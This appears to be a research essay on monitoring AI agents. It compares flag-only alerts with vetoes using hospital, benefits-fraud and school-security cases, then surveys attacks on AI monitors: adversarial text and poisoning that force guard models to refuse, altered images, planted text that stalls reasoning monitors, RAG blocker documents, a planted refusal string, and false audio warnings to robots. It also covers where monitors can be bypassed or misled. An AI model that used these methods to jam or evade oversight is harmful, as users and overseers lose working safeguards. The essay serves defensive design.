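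An alarm can be useful even if only 1 per cent of its flags are correct. If each check takes two minutes, finding one harmful action takes about 200 minutes, which is worthwhile if the action would have wiped a company's database. But the person has to look properly at each of the hundred or so false alarms. A veto-only monitor with the same error rates blocks just as many harmless actions, but in a design like Claude Code's auto mode, the agent deals with most of these blocks by trying another route, so they take up little human attention.

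### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used flag-only monitors on a large scale, and researchers have checked the alerts against what happened to the patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released one such monitor, the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The model gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score is high enough, and the staff decide what to do.

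In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Patient Safety Solutions, a site about medical errors, reports that the model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but caught only 33 per cent of those with sepsis, and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

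The base rate explains only part of this poor result. The figures imply that roughly one hospitalisation in fifteen involved sepsis, so sepsis was much more common than Axelsson's intrusions. The model was also a weak detector. It flagged 33 per cent of the patients with sepsis and 17 per cent of those without, so an alert only roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis.

Later studies mostly agree about the original model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and calculated a score of 0.65 for the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. Results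 varied widely between hospitals, so the average may not describe any one of them well.

Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. At that detection rate, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the original.

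Two of the sites show the effect of the base rate. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it flagged only 4 per cent of patients without sepsis, compared with 12 per cent in Oregon. Yet a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon (26 per cent) than in Cleveland (20 per cent), because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

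The workload also depends on how staff use the alerts. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next twelve hours, a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest adding a quick check, such as a bedside visit by a nurse, to sort real cases from false alarms.

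These figures show that hundreds of hospitals have bought a monitor whose alerts are usually wrong, and Axelsson expected people to stop paying attention in that situation. The figures don't measure how often doctors and nurses ignored an alert, or whether the alerts saved lives.

### What people do with constant prompts

Anthropic has measured inattention more directly. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers worked in a specially built environment, where they approved or rejected the agent's commands. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

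Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Human review would have added very little to the monitor. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent. The testers mostly caught what auto mode also caught. A person with a low overall score can still be a useful backup if they catch different mistakes from the machine.

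This result has several limitations. Anthropic was testing its own product, just before giving it to more customers. The testers were not risking their own code, and might have taken more care with a real project. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

More importantly for flag-only monitors, the testers saw routine permission prompts rather than rare alarms, so the study is good evidence against asking about everything but weaker evidence against asking rarely. A prompt that appears before ordinary commands doesn't warn the user that a particular command is unusual. A monitor that wrongly flagged commands as often as auto mode wrongly blocks them would interrupt a user about once in every 250 harmless commands, and its alerts could explain why the command was flagged. People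 might read such alerts properly. Claude Code's users reject the agent's plans far more often than its permission prompts, which suggests that they pay attention to less frequent and more substantial questions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had marked for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but these users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those in each mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

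### When an institution treats a flag as a verdict

People can also trust a flag too much. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to process benefits and look for fraud. It used simple rules rather than machine learning, but it resembled a monitor in that it compared records and picked out suspicious cases.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020) describes how a flag led to a penalty. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, the agency's rules treated the silence as deliberate fraud. The software could not judge intent, and certain multiple-choice answers had the same result even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

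MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS began collecting the debt from tax refunds, and the agency could later take part of the person's wages. One woman who hadn't answered an online questionnaire faced a bill of $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, having stopped claiming benefits long before.

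Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had paid or owed a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had started the case and then referred it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 per cent. Altogether it withdrew about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent. The widely quoted 93 per cent error rate, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

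In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. So MiDAS was considerably better at flagging possible overpayments than the reversal rates suggest. The main error was treating a mismatch in the records as proof of intent to cheat.

The cases that went to an investigator compare more fairly with a flag-only monitor, because a person was at least involved. Involving a person seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But the court found that staff could make fraud determinations using the same rules as the software, so a human decision wasn't necessarily independent.

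Staff and software also made the same mistake with the evidence. The agency had spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked for one month and then claimed benefits could appear to have worked while claiming. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72 per cent of the reversals to this practice, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so some people who had committed fraud may also have benefited.

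A consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed and get a manager's approval to disagree with it. The firm also recommended that the agency change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Requiring approval to disagree makes agreeing with the system easier, so an examiner in a hurry will tend to agree.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

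In Baltimore County, Maryland, police handcuffed a student even though human reviewers had correctly judged an AI system's alert. The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes how trained safety staff review each alert and confirm or cancel it. Only a confirmed alert should lead to a call to the police, but principals and others also receive the alerts for information.

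At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, Omnilert raised an alert at Kenwood High School. The reviewers cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. Police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. They handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a student who had been holding a bag of crisps (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

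The state's inspector general for education later investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and zoomed in on the student's hand. Zooming in may have hidden the message cancelling the alert. Fifteen people in the school system and the police had received the alert. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

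The review process worked, but the alert also reached someone outside it who could call the police. By the time officers arrived, an uncertain reading of an image had become a report of a person with a weapon, with no mention that the alert had been cancelled. A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, where they searched and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

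Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police. On Axelsson's account, staff should have learned to ignore them. The principal instead overreacted, perhaps because a principal who ignores a real gun may be held responsible for a massacre, while a false alarm mostly harms the student. A programmer who clicks through prompts avoids the certain nuisance of checking them and risks only an unlikely disaster. People can therefore ignore alerts in one setting and overreact to them in another, even when the hit rate is equally low.

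### Do flags keep harm reversible and people accountable?

Defenders of flag-only monitors can reply that these are failures of institutions, and that institutions can correct them. A flag doesn't delete anything or deny anybody a benefit. A person can review the case and be held responsible for a bad decision. An automatic veto takes effect before anyone reviews it.

Michigan gives this reply some support. The agency often collected money months or years after finding fraud, so there was time to undo many findings before anyone lost money. In the interim figures for cases with staff involvement, it owed a refund in only 13 per cent of the reversals. It eventually set out to repay more than $20.8 million across all the reviewed cases. But money is unusually easy to return. Allen, by contrast, is in therapy and avoids the benches where police stopped him, according to The Baltimore Banner.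 A flag also can't make the monitored action reversible. If an agent has already published a company's passwords, an alert helps the company change them but can't undo the publication.

Accountability was even slower. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) records that the agency's director ordered an end to automatic fraud decisions after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The system had been running for almost two years by then. The director still defended the practice the next month, when a federal official wrote that an automated system may not make such determinations.

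In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled 4–3 that people wrongly accused of fraud could seek money from the state (Detroit Free Press, *Thousands of unemployed in Michigan wrongly accused of fraud can seek cash*, 2022). But a federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity from the remaining claims against them (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and several chances to appeal before they lost any money, and that no clearly established law showed that this was inadequate. It did not decide whether the forms had violated the plaintiffs' rights.

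A right of appeal also does little for people who don't know they need to use it. The district court found that many claimants learned of the findings only after the deadline to appeal, because of errors in sending out notices. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while 62,784 were never appealed. An appeal is useful only if the person affected learns of the finding in time and the case goes to someone who can consider new evidence. In the interim review, 15 per cent of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and got new information, a step it could have tried before making the accusation.

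The number of alarms relative to the number of people available to check them matters just as much. Baltimore County's reviewers could dismiss thousands of alerts because checking them was part of their job and each needed only a quick look at an image. A programmer has other work to do, and one way to protect their attention is to let a monitor with a veto handle the routine cases, as OpenAI's Auto-review does for Codex. The veto then makes human review more practical, because the few questions that remain are worth reading.

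People also need enough time to act on a flag. The newer sepsis model typically gave about two to ten hours' warning in the cases it caught, depending on the hospital, which is long enough for a nurse to visit and a doctor to order tests. An AI agent can send a file or delete a database within seconds. For actions like these, a flag is useful only if the agent waits for a reply, which lets the monitor stop work until someone answers.

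## Can outsiders make a monitor block what they choose?

The wrongful blocks and false alarms described so far were accidents. An outsider can also cause them on purpose by getting the monitor to see something that looks dangerous. This is a form of denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its rightful users. The usual kind floods a server with more traffic than it can handle. Here the attacker makes the monitor reject requests it should allow, without getting anything harmful past it.

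A denial-of-service attack makes a monitor block something it should allow. Researchers have studied these attacks far less than jailbreaks, in which someone disguises a harmful request so that the monitor lets it through.

Ordinary error rates are a poor guide to this risk. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless commands, but Anthropic measured that rate on its employees' normal work. An attacker would search for the rare inputs that make a monitor block harmless commands and then use them repeatedly.

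### Locked accounts and false takedown notices

Many websites lock an account after a few wrong passwords, to stop thieves from guessing the password. Anyone who knows the username can lock out the owner by typing wrong passwords on purpose. The attacker never gets into the account, and the lock works as designed. Even a short lock could keep a rival from bidding in the last minutes of an online auction.

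Copyright law has a similar weakness. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 lets a website that hosts other people's material avoid liability for infringement if it promptly removes whatever a copyright owner complains about. This gives the website a strong reason to remove material before checking the complaint, and people have sent false complaints to take down competitors' pages and unwelcome criticism. If the person who posted the material objects, the website normally restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues, but a news story may no longer matter by then.

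Both rules help prevent real damage from stolen accounts and pirated films. Outsiders can abuse the rules because the system acts on a signal that almost anyone can send.

### Attacks on guard models

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested whether AI safeguards have the same weakness. Their paper, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024, considers four kinds of attacker. Two of them insert a short text into the template that a user's software wraps around every request, for example by offering people a doctored template. One of these two knows the safeguard's internal parameters, while the other can only send it requests and observe the results. The other two attackers poison the examples that a company uses to train its model, so that the model learns to refuse harmless requests. One wants it to refuse all the time, and the other only when a request contains a chosen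 innocent-looking sentence, called a trigger.

The targets included several chatbots with built-in refusals and three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of models that label requests as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of harmless requests that three of the targets refused. In the first two rows, the attacker's text came at the end of the request.

| What the attacker does | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
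|---|---|---|---|
| Adds text, knowing the model's parameters | 97.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Adds text found by trial and error | 85.1% | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Poisons the training examples | not tested | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Poisons the training examples and adds a trigger | not tested | 77.8% | 12.5% |

The text that made Llama Guard 3 block harmless requests was about 30 characters long and consisted of English words that made little sense together. Llama Guard 3, the newest of the three versions, was the easiest to trigger. When the text appeared at a random place in the request, the original Llama Guard blocked 54 per cent of harmless requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 84 per cent.

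Adding just 20 poisoned examples to GPT-3.5's training data made it refuse 78 per cent of requests that contained a trigger. The attacker therefore needed access to both the training data and the user's requests.

All these models are now old, and GPT-4o already resisted much better than GPT-3.5. Text built to trigger Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o less than 1 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protected it, although it doesn't normally reason at length before it answers.

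A newer attack doesn't require any access to the user's software. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless photographs slightly, in ways meant to be invisible to people. An attacker could post such a picture online and wait for others to use it, without needing to know what they would ask. Four guard models that check images and text together blocked 76 to 86 per cent of ordinary requests that included an altered picture. They had accepted almost all of the same requests with the original picture. In a test on one guard model, compressing or blurring the altered pictures only reduced the attack's success rate from 78 per cent to between 61 and 71 per cent.

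This attack requires the guard model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. All four of these models were freely downloadable. Pictures made to fool one guard model fooled another less than 4 per cent of the time. A company that keeps its monitor private is therefore much harder to attack this way than one that uses a freely downloadable model.

The attacker could also choose which offence the monitor flagged. Llama Guard 3 Vision applied the violent crime label to about 80 per cent of pictures altered to trigger it, and the rate was about the same for sex-related crime. If a company suspended accounts because of such a label, much as Michigan's unemployment agency treated mismatched records as fraud, an innocent user could lose their account as well as the blocked request.

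### Keeping a monitor from reaching a verdict

An attacker can also stop an agent by making its monitor reason for too long. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They planted text in material an agent would read, such as a web page or a file. This text made the monitor write a needlessly long safety analysis, and the agent couldn't act until the analysis ended.

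The planted text made monitors write roughly 13 to 63 times as much as usual. Six earlier methods of wasting a model's computing time produced at most 1.2 times the usual output on the one monitor where the researchers compared them. In tests with complete agents, the delay grew by up to 148 times. When several agents shared a monitor, one planted document could delay them all because their requests waited in the same queue.

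Unlike the altered pictures, this attack transferred well to other models. Zhou and colleagues developed the text on one small open model, and it worked on eight others, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant, since they sometimes followed the planted structure more faithfully and wrote even more.

A time limit would end the delay, but the designer must then decide whether to allow or block an action the monitor hasn't finished judging. Allowing it (fail-open) would give the attacker a way past the monitor, and blocking it (fail-closed) would let the attacker deny service. A monitor that first answers only yes or no, as auto mode's does, gives an attacker less reasoning to prolong, at least until a command reaches its slower second stage.

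### Documents that make a system refuse

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These documents may include web pages, reviews or customer feedback, which strangers can write. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tried to block a particular question by adding a single "blocker" document to a database of millions. In tests with six small open models, the systems then failed to answer 28 to 73 per cent of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model and the set-up. The refusals typically cited a lack of information or a safety concern.

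None of the blockers ever turned up in response to a question other than the one it targeted, so the rest of the system kept working and its owner had little reason to suspect anything. A business could use blockers to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, and someone with a criminal record could use them to hide old news reports. A refusal is also harder to catch than a lie, because it contains no false claim to check.

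In these systems, the refusal comes from the model that answers the question, not from a separate monitor. The weakness is still relevant to monitors because it comes partly from the model's caution. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark were more vulnerable to jamming. The blockers rarely worked on any model except the one they were made for. Blockers made specifically for GPT-4o blocked one question in ten.

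Later work made the attack easier to carry out and harder to notice. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted text that directly triggers a model's safety refusal, and a single text could block several different questions. GPT-4 refused about 79 per cent of the targeted questions in one collection but no more than 30 per cent in the other two. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, aimed instead for fluent answers that never commit to anything, and succeeded more than 79 per cent of the time, mostly on older open models. A company that watched only for a jump in refusals would miss these answers.

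Strangers have already made a model refuse outside the laboratory. Anthropic published a test string that made its model Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handles a refusal, but strangers could also plant the string in material that Claude would read. *Blocking Claude*, a first-hand blog account, reports that Claude ended conversations after reading web pages or files that contained the string, though it seemed to ignore it in some parts of a page, such as HTML headers. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post written in the voice of an AI agent, someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia discussion page, and every session that fetched the page then stopped.

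Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that if an application stored the string from the page in a conversation's history, every later request in that conversation would fail until somebody removed the string. Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

Frichette also points out that people could use the string to avoid scrutiny. A customer could stop an automated compliance check by including the string in the material to be checked. If the surrounding software then accepted unchecked material, the forced refusal would let harmful material through.

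The same trick has defensive uses. Lee and Park (2025), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, hid text in websites to make malicious agents refuse to continue, for instance when they were collecting personal information. The text stopped the agents more than 80 per cent of the time in tests that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an outsider's text can still stop fairly recent models. Stopping a harmless agent may be harder, because these agents were doing something harmful and the text only had to draw attention to it.

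### Shouting at a robot

Anyone within earshot can stop a robot that listens for warnings. This is useful because a person shouting at a robot arm may be about to lose a finger. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) examines what happens when the warning is false.

Four AI models each received a generated picture of a room, a household task and a transcript of what a robot had supposedly heard, and had to choose the robot's next action. Some transcripts contained a short false warning, such as an order to stop or a report of a fault. With a prompt that treated audio as trustworthy, the five most effective warnings stopped the robot in 45 to 84 per cent of trials, depending on the model. Without a false warning, such stops happened less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

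Adding different warnings reliably helped the attacker, but repeating the same one didn't. Three different warnings stopped the robot in 79 to 98 per cent of trials. The models seem to have treated them as independent pieces of evidence, which would be sensible if they came from different people, but a single hidden loudspeaker could play all three.

The highest figure, 98.3 per cent, came from Gemini 3 Flash at a single decision. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to longer conversations, but the highest rate of full stops in the four-turn conversations tested was 87 per cent.

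Steinberg and Gal tried seven versions of the robot's instructions, including the trusting one. Telling the models to distrust all audio cut the average rate of false stops from 68 to 12 per cent. But every model then responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards. This is hard to avoid because a true warning and a false one can have identical transcripts, and a rule based only on the transcript gives the same result for both.

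Even when the robot fully stopped less often, it didn't always continue its task. Under the same instructions, the model Qwen3-VL fully stopped in only 10 per cent of attacks, but in another 88 per cent it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing the task. It sometimes did this without any attack, so the instructions may have caused some of the disruption.

Less safety training wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The attack stopped a version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training removed 14.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it stopped the original (13.8 per cent). This suggests that a general readiness to follow instructions can be enough for the attack to work, at least in this model.

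The decisions were simulated, with no physical robot or microphone. The model was both the agent and its own safety check, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about separate monitors. A separate monitor given the same transcript would still have difficulty telling a true alarm from a false one.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy would be a monitor that is harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences against jailbreaks, and both reduced the attack's success. But the defended monitors caught fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones. Changes to the system around the monitor look more promising, though each has a drawback.

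One defence is to control who can raise an alarm. A robot might obey a stop order only from a registered voice, but then a visitor who sees a child in danger couldn't stop it. The check also has to happen outside the model. When Steinberg and Gal labelled the operator's voice as verified and the attacker's as unknown, false stops fell clearly for only one of the four models. Sending the operator's orders through a separate text channel worked better. Single warnings then succeeded about 2 to 4 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 14 per cent when everything came through audio.

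A monitor for software agents can go further and exclude from its input the web pages and files that strangers write, as auto mode's monitor and the critic in Google's Chrome do. The monitor then loses context that might have shown why an action was dangerous or harmless.

Another remedy is to check an alarm against independent evidence. In the robot tests, false reports of something a camera could see, such as a spill, rarely worked. A false report of an overheating motor worked more often, but a temperature sensor in the motor could have exposed it. But sensors cost money and can fail, and checking takes time that a person in real danger may not have. Steinberg and Gal also recommend hardware interlocks, which physically stop a machine under set conditions regardless of the model's output.

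For images, independent evidence could come from a second guard model of a different design, with the system blocking only when both models flag the image. Shi and colleagues' altered images rarely fooled a second model, so this rule should defeat most of them unless the attacker has the weights of both models. But the rule would also miss more harmful images. If each model catches 90 per cent of them and the models' errors are independent, they will both flag only 81 per cent, so the miss rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

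Designers can also limit how much a single block stops. A service can reject one picture without suspending the account, or discard one suspicious document and answer from the rest. Frichette recommends removing the offending text from a conversation before trying again, so that it doesn't get later messages blocked too. A website can slow down password guesses from one internet address instead of locking the account, although a thief with many addresses then gets more guesses.

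In auto mode, most blocks already stop only one command, but three denials in a row stop the agent. An outsider who could provoke three denials could end an unattended overnight job. Raising the limit would make this harder, but would also give a hijacked agent more chances to find a harmful command that the monitor misses.

Someone who could trigger one of Claude Fable 5's classifiers could also push the rest of a conversation onto the weaker fallback model. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, all the successful hijackings came through its fallback models, so an attacker might force a block to reach an easier target.

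## What must hold for a veto to be effective?

Protecting a monitor from false triggers achieves little if harmful actions can get past it. Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1970s, when people with different security clearances began to share computers and any of them might write a program to read someone else's secrets.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force to build its systems around a reference monitor. This component checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and compares it with what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

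1. Programs can never skip the check.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it works.

If some programs can skip the check, an attacker only needs to get one of them to do what the check would have blocked. Operating systems in 1972 checked their users' programs but mostly not their own code, because that code needed access to all of memory. A flaw anywhere in the operating system could therefore expose every user's data.

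If somebody can tamper with the monitor or its list of permissions, it may keep approving and refusing requests as usual while its verdicts no longer mean anything. If the monitor is too large to analyse, nobody can know whether a program could bypass or alter it. Anderson took "small enough" to mean small enough to prove correct. He thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of the time, which had upwards of 100,000 instructions.

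*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists the unavoidable check, which it calls complete mediation, as one of eight design principles. The check has to work during start-up, crash recovery, maintenance and shutdown as well as in normal use. It also needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Designers should be wary of reusing a stored verdict, because the person's permissions may have changed since it was made.

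Under another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The designers of a large system will always forget something. If they forget to permit an access, a user soon complains, whereas an access they forget to forbid stays open and may go unnoticed for years.

This reasoning assumes that someone notices a wrongful refusal. An AI agent often tries another route after a refusal, so the user may never hear about it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought refusals could do harm. They counted an intruder's blocking of rightful users as a security violation, alongside an intruder's reading or altering of data.

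Smith (2012) judged in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that some of the principles had become standard practice, but that simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Both are also difficult to achieve in today's AI monitors.

### Where AI monitors fall short

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't attempt complete mediation, since its classifier skips file reading and edits inside the project. Anthropic accepts unchecked edits because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. The classifier closes part of this gap by judging later commands by their effects, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program would do. Auto mode also suspends standing permissions that would let risky commands skip the classifier, but Anthropic expects its list of these permissions to be incomplete, so some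 risky commands may still run unchecked.

A monitor that skips edits has much less to check, but the protection then depends partly on version control, which helps only if somebody looks at the changes before the code does any damage.

OpenAI's Auto-review receives only a small share of actions, because Codex does most of its work inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues explain that fixed rules there limit where Codex can write and, by default, keep it off the network. The sandbox applies simple rules to every attempt to cross its boundary, and the Auto-review model decides only on exceptions. This makes the arrangement closer to Anderson's design than the small share suggests. Users weaken it when they write rules that let whole classes of commands leave the sandbox without review.

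Identifying who made a request is harder with agents than with people at terminals. Claude Code can delegate part of a job to a second agent, called a "subagent". The classifier that monitors the work then receives the first agent's instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so whatever the subagent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when it is still clear that the agent, not the user, chose the task. The classifier also reviews the subagent's work at the end, but can then only add a warning.

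Language models also allow a new form of tampering. In Anderson's systems, an attacker had to alter the monitor's code or data, but the text a language model reads can change its verdict while the code stays intact. Testers at OpenAI found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such reviewers ever to offer firm guarantees.

As a defence, Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and the results of its tools from the classifier. This doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much, since a version that received both did worse on the test of overeager actions. But if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up.

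Verification is the requirement that AI monitors are furthest from meeting. Llama Guard 4, a model built for monitoring, has 12 billion parameters, and nobody knows how to work out from them what it will do with every input. A deeper problem, even for a smaller network, is that a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as correct, and nobody has one for "an action the user would want". Companies instead measure error rates on samples, which proves nothing about untested inputs.

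### Fixed rules for declared actions

Three systems published in 2026 put a fixed program in the path of an agent's actions, as Anderson proposed, and limit what they leave to a learned model.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) suits agents that work through a known set of tools. Developers write a policy in advance, and a small core program checks each tool call against it. The core is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the program.

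Suppose an agent should send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice, once. The policy requires that the text come from a program that removes the private fields, that the address come from the company directory, and that the agent send only one message. The core keeps a record of earlier calls, including where each piece of data came from. It rejects the raw report, any other address, and a second message. It counts the send before the mail program runs, so a failed attempt also uses up the one permitted send.

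The proofs cover the core's logic. For example, they show that its test of where a piece of text came from matches a mathematical definition. They don't cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the core. The developers also have to describe the tools accurately and label the data correctly. If the program that removes private fields misses one, the core will let that field out.

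The policy can have gaps too. The original version required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls recorded during their tests, this version allowed five that had the wrong text, even though the core was working exactly as proved. They then added a rule about the text's origin, which stopped all five.

In one set of trials, attacks led an unguarded Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs, and an unguarded Hermes model in one of 20. Neither model did so with Agenra. But a simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand did just as well, and in trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard. So these trials are weak evidence that the proofs make an agent safer in practice. The proofs are more clearly useful when somebody wants to change the policy, as discussed below.

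### Checking what a command does

A programming agent can run any command, and the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, therefore runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the results.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the real files and holds back the command's network requests. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as those to open a file or contact another computer. It uses these calls to infer a list of simple actions, such as "copy" or "upload". A policy engine written in Lean checks the list against a policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

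The engine also tracks where sensitive data has gone. In the researchers' example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not send it the company's server inventory. Tether allows the first upload of the report. The agent then copies the inventory into the report and issues the same upload command again. Tether blocks this second upload because the report has inherited the inventory's "sensitive" label.

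Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two collections of programming and system administration tasks. They compared Tether with two versions of auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5, one with its default rules and one with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Attack sessions stopped (of 344) | Harmless sessions blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
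| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

These rates are per session, so they don't contradict the much lower rate of wrongful blocks per command that Anthropic reports. Auto mode also sometimes gave a different verdict when the researchers reran it on the same session, which a fixed policy engine wouldn't do.

The perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could observe and interpret every action, which favours Tether. The researchers also refined the policy on sessions from these benchmarks, so it might block more harmless work elsewhere. They estimate that 28 per cent of sessions in one collection and 22 per cent in the other need a judgement about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. For instance, malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit can look like any other edit at the level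 of system calls.

Most of Tether's 74 wrongful blocks came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't mentioned. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files in passing. Tether can't detect whether a program used what it opened, so it treats everything opened as used.

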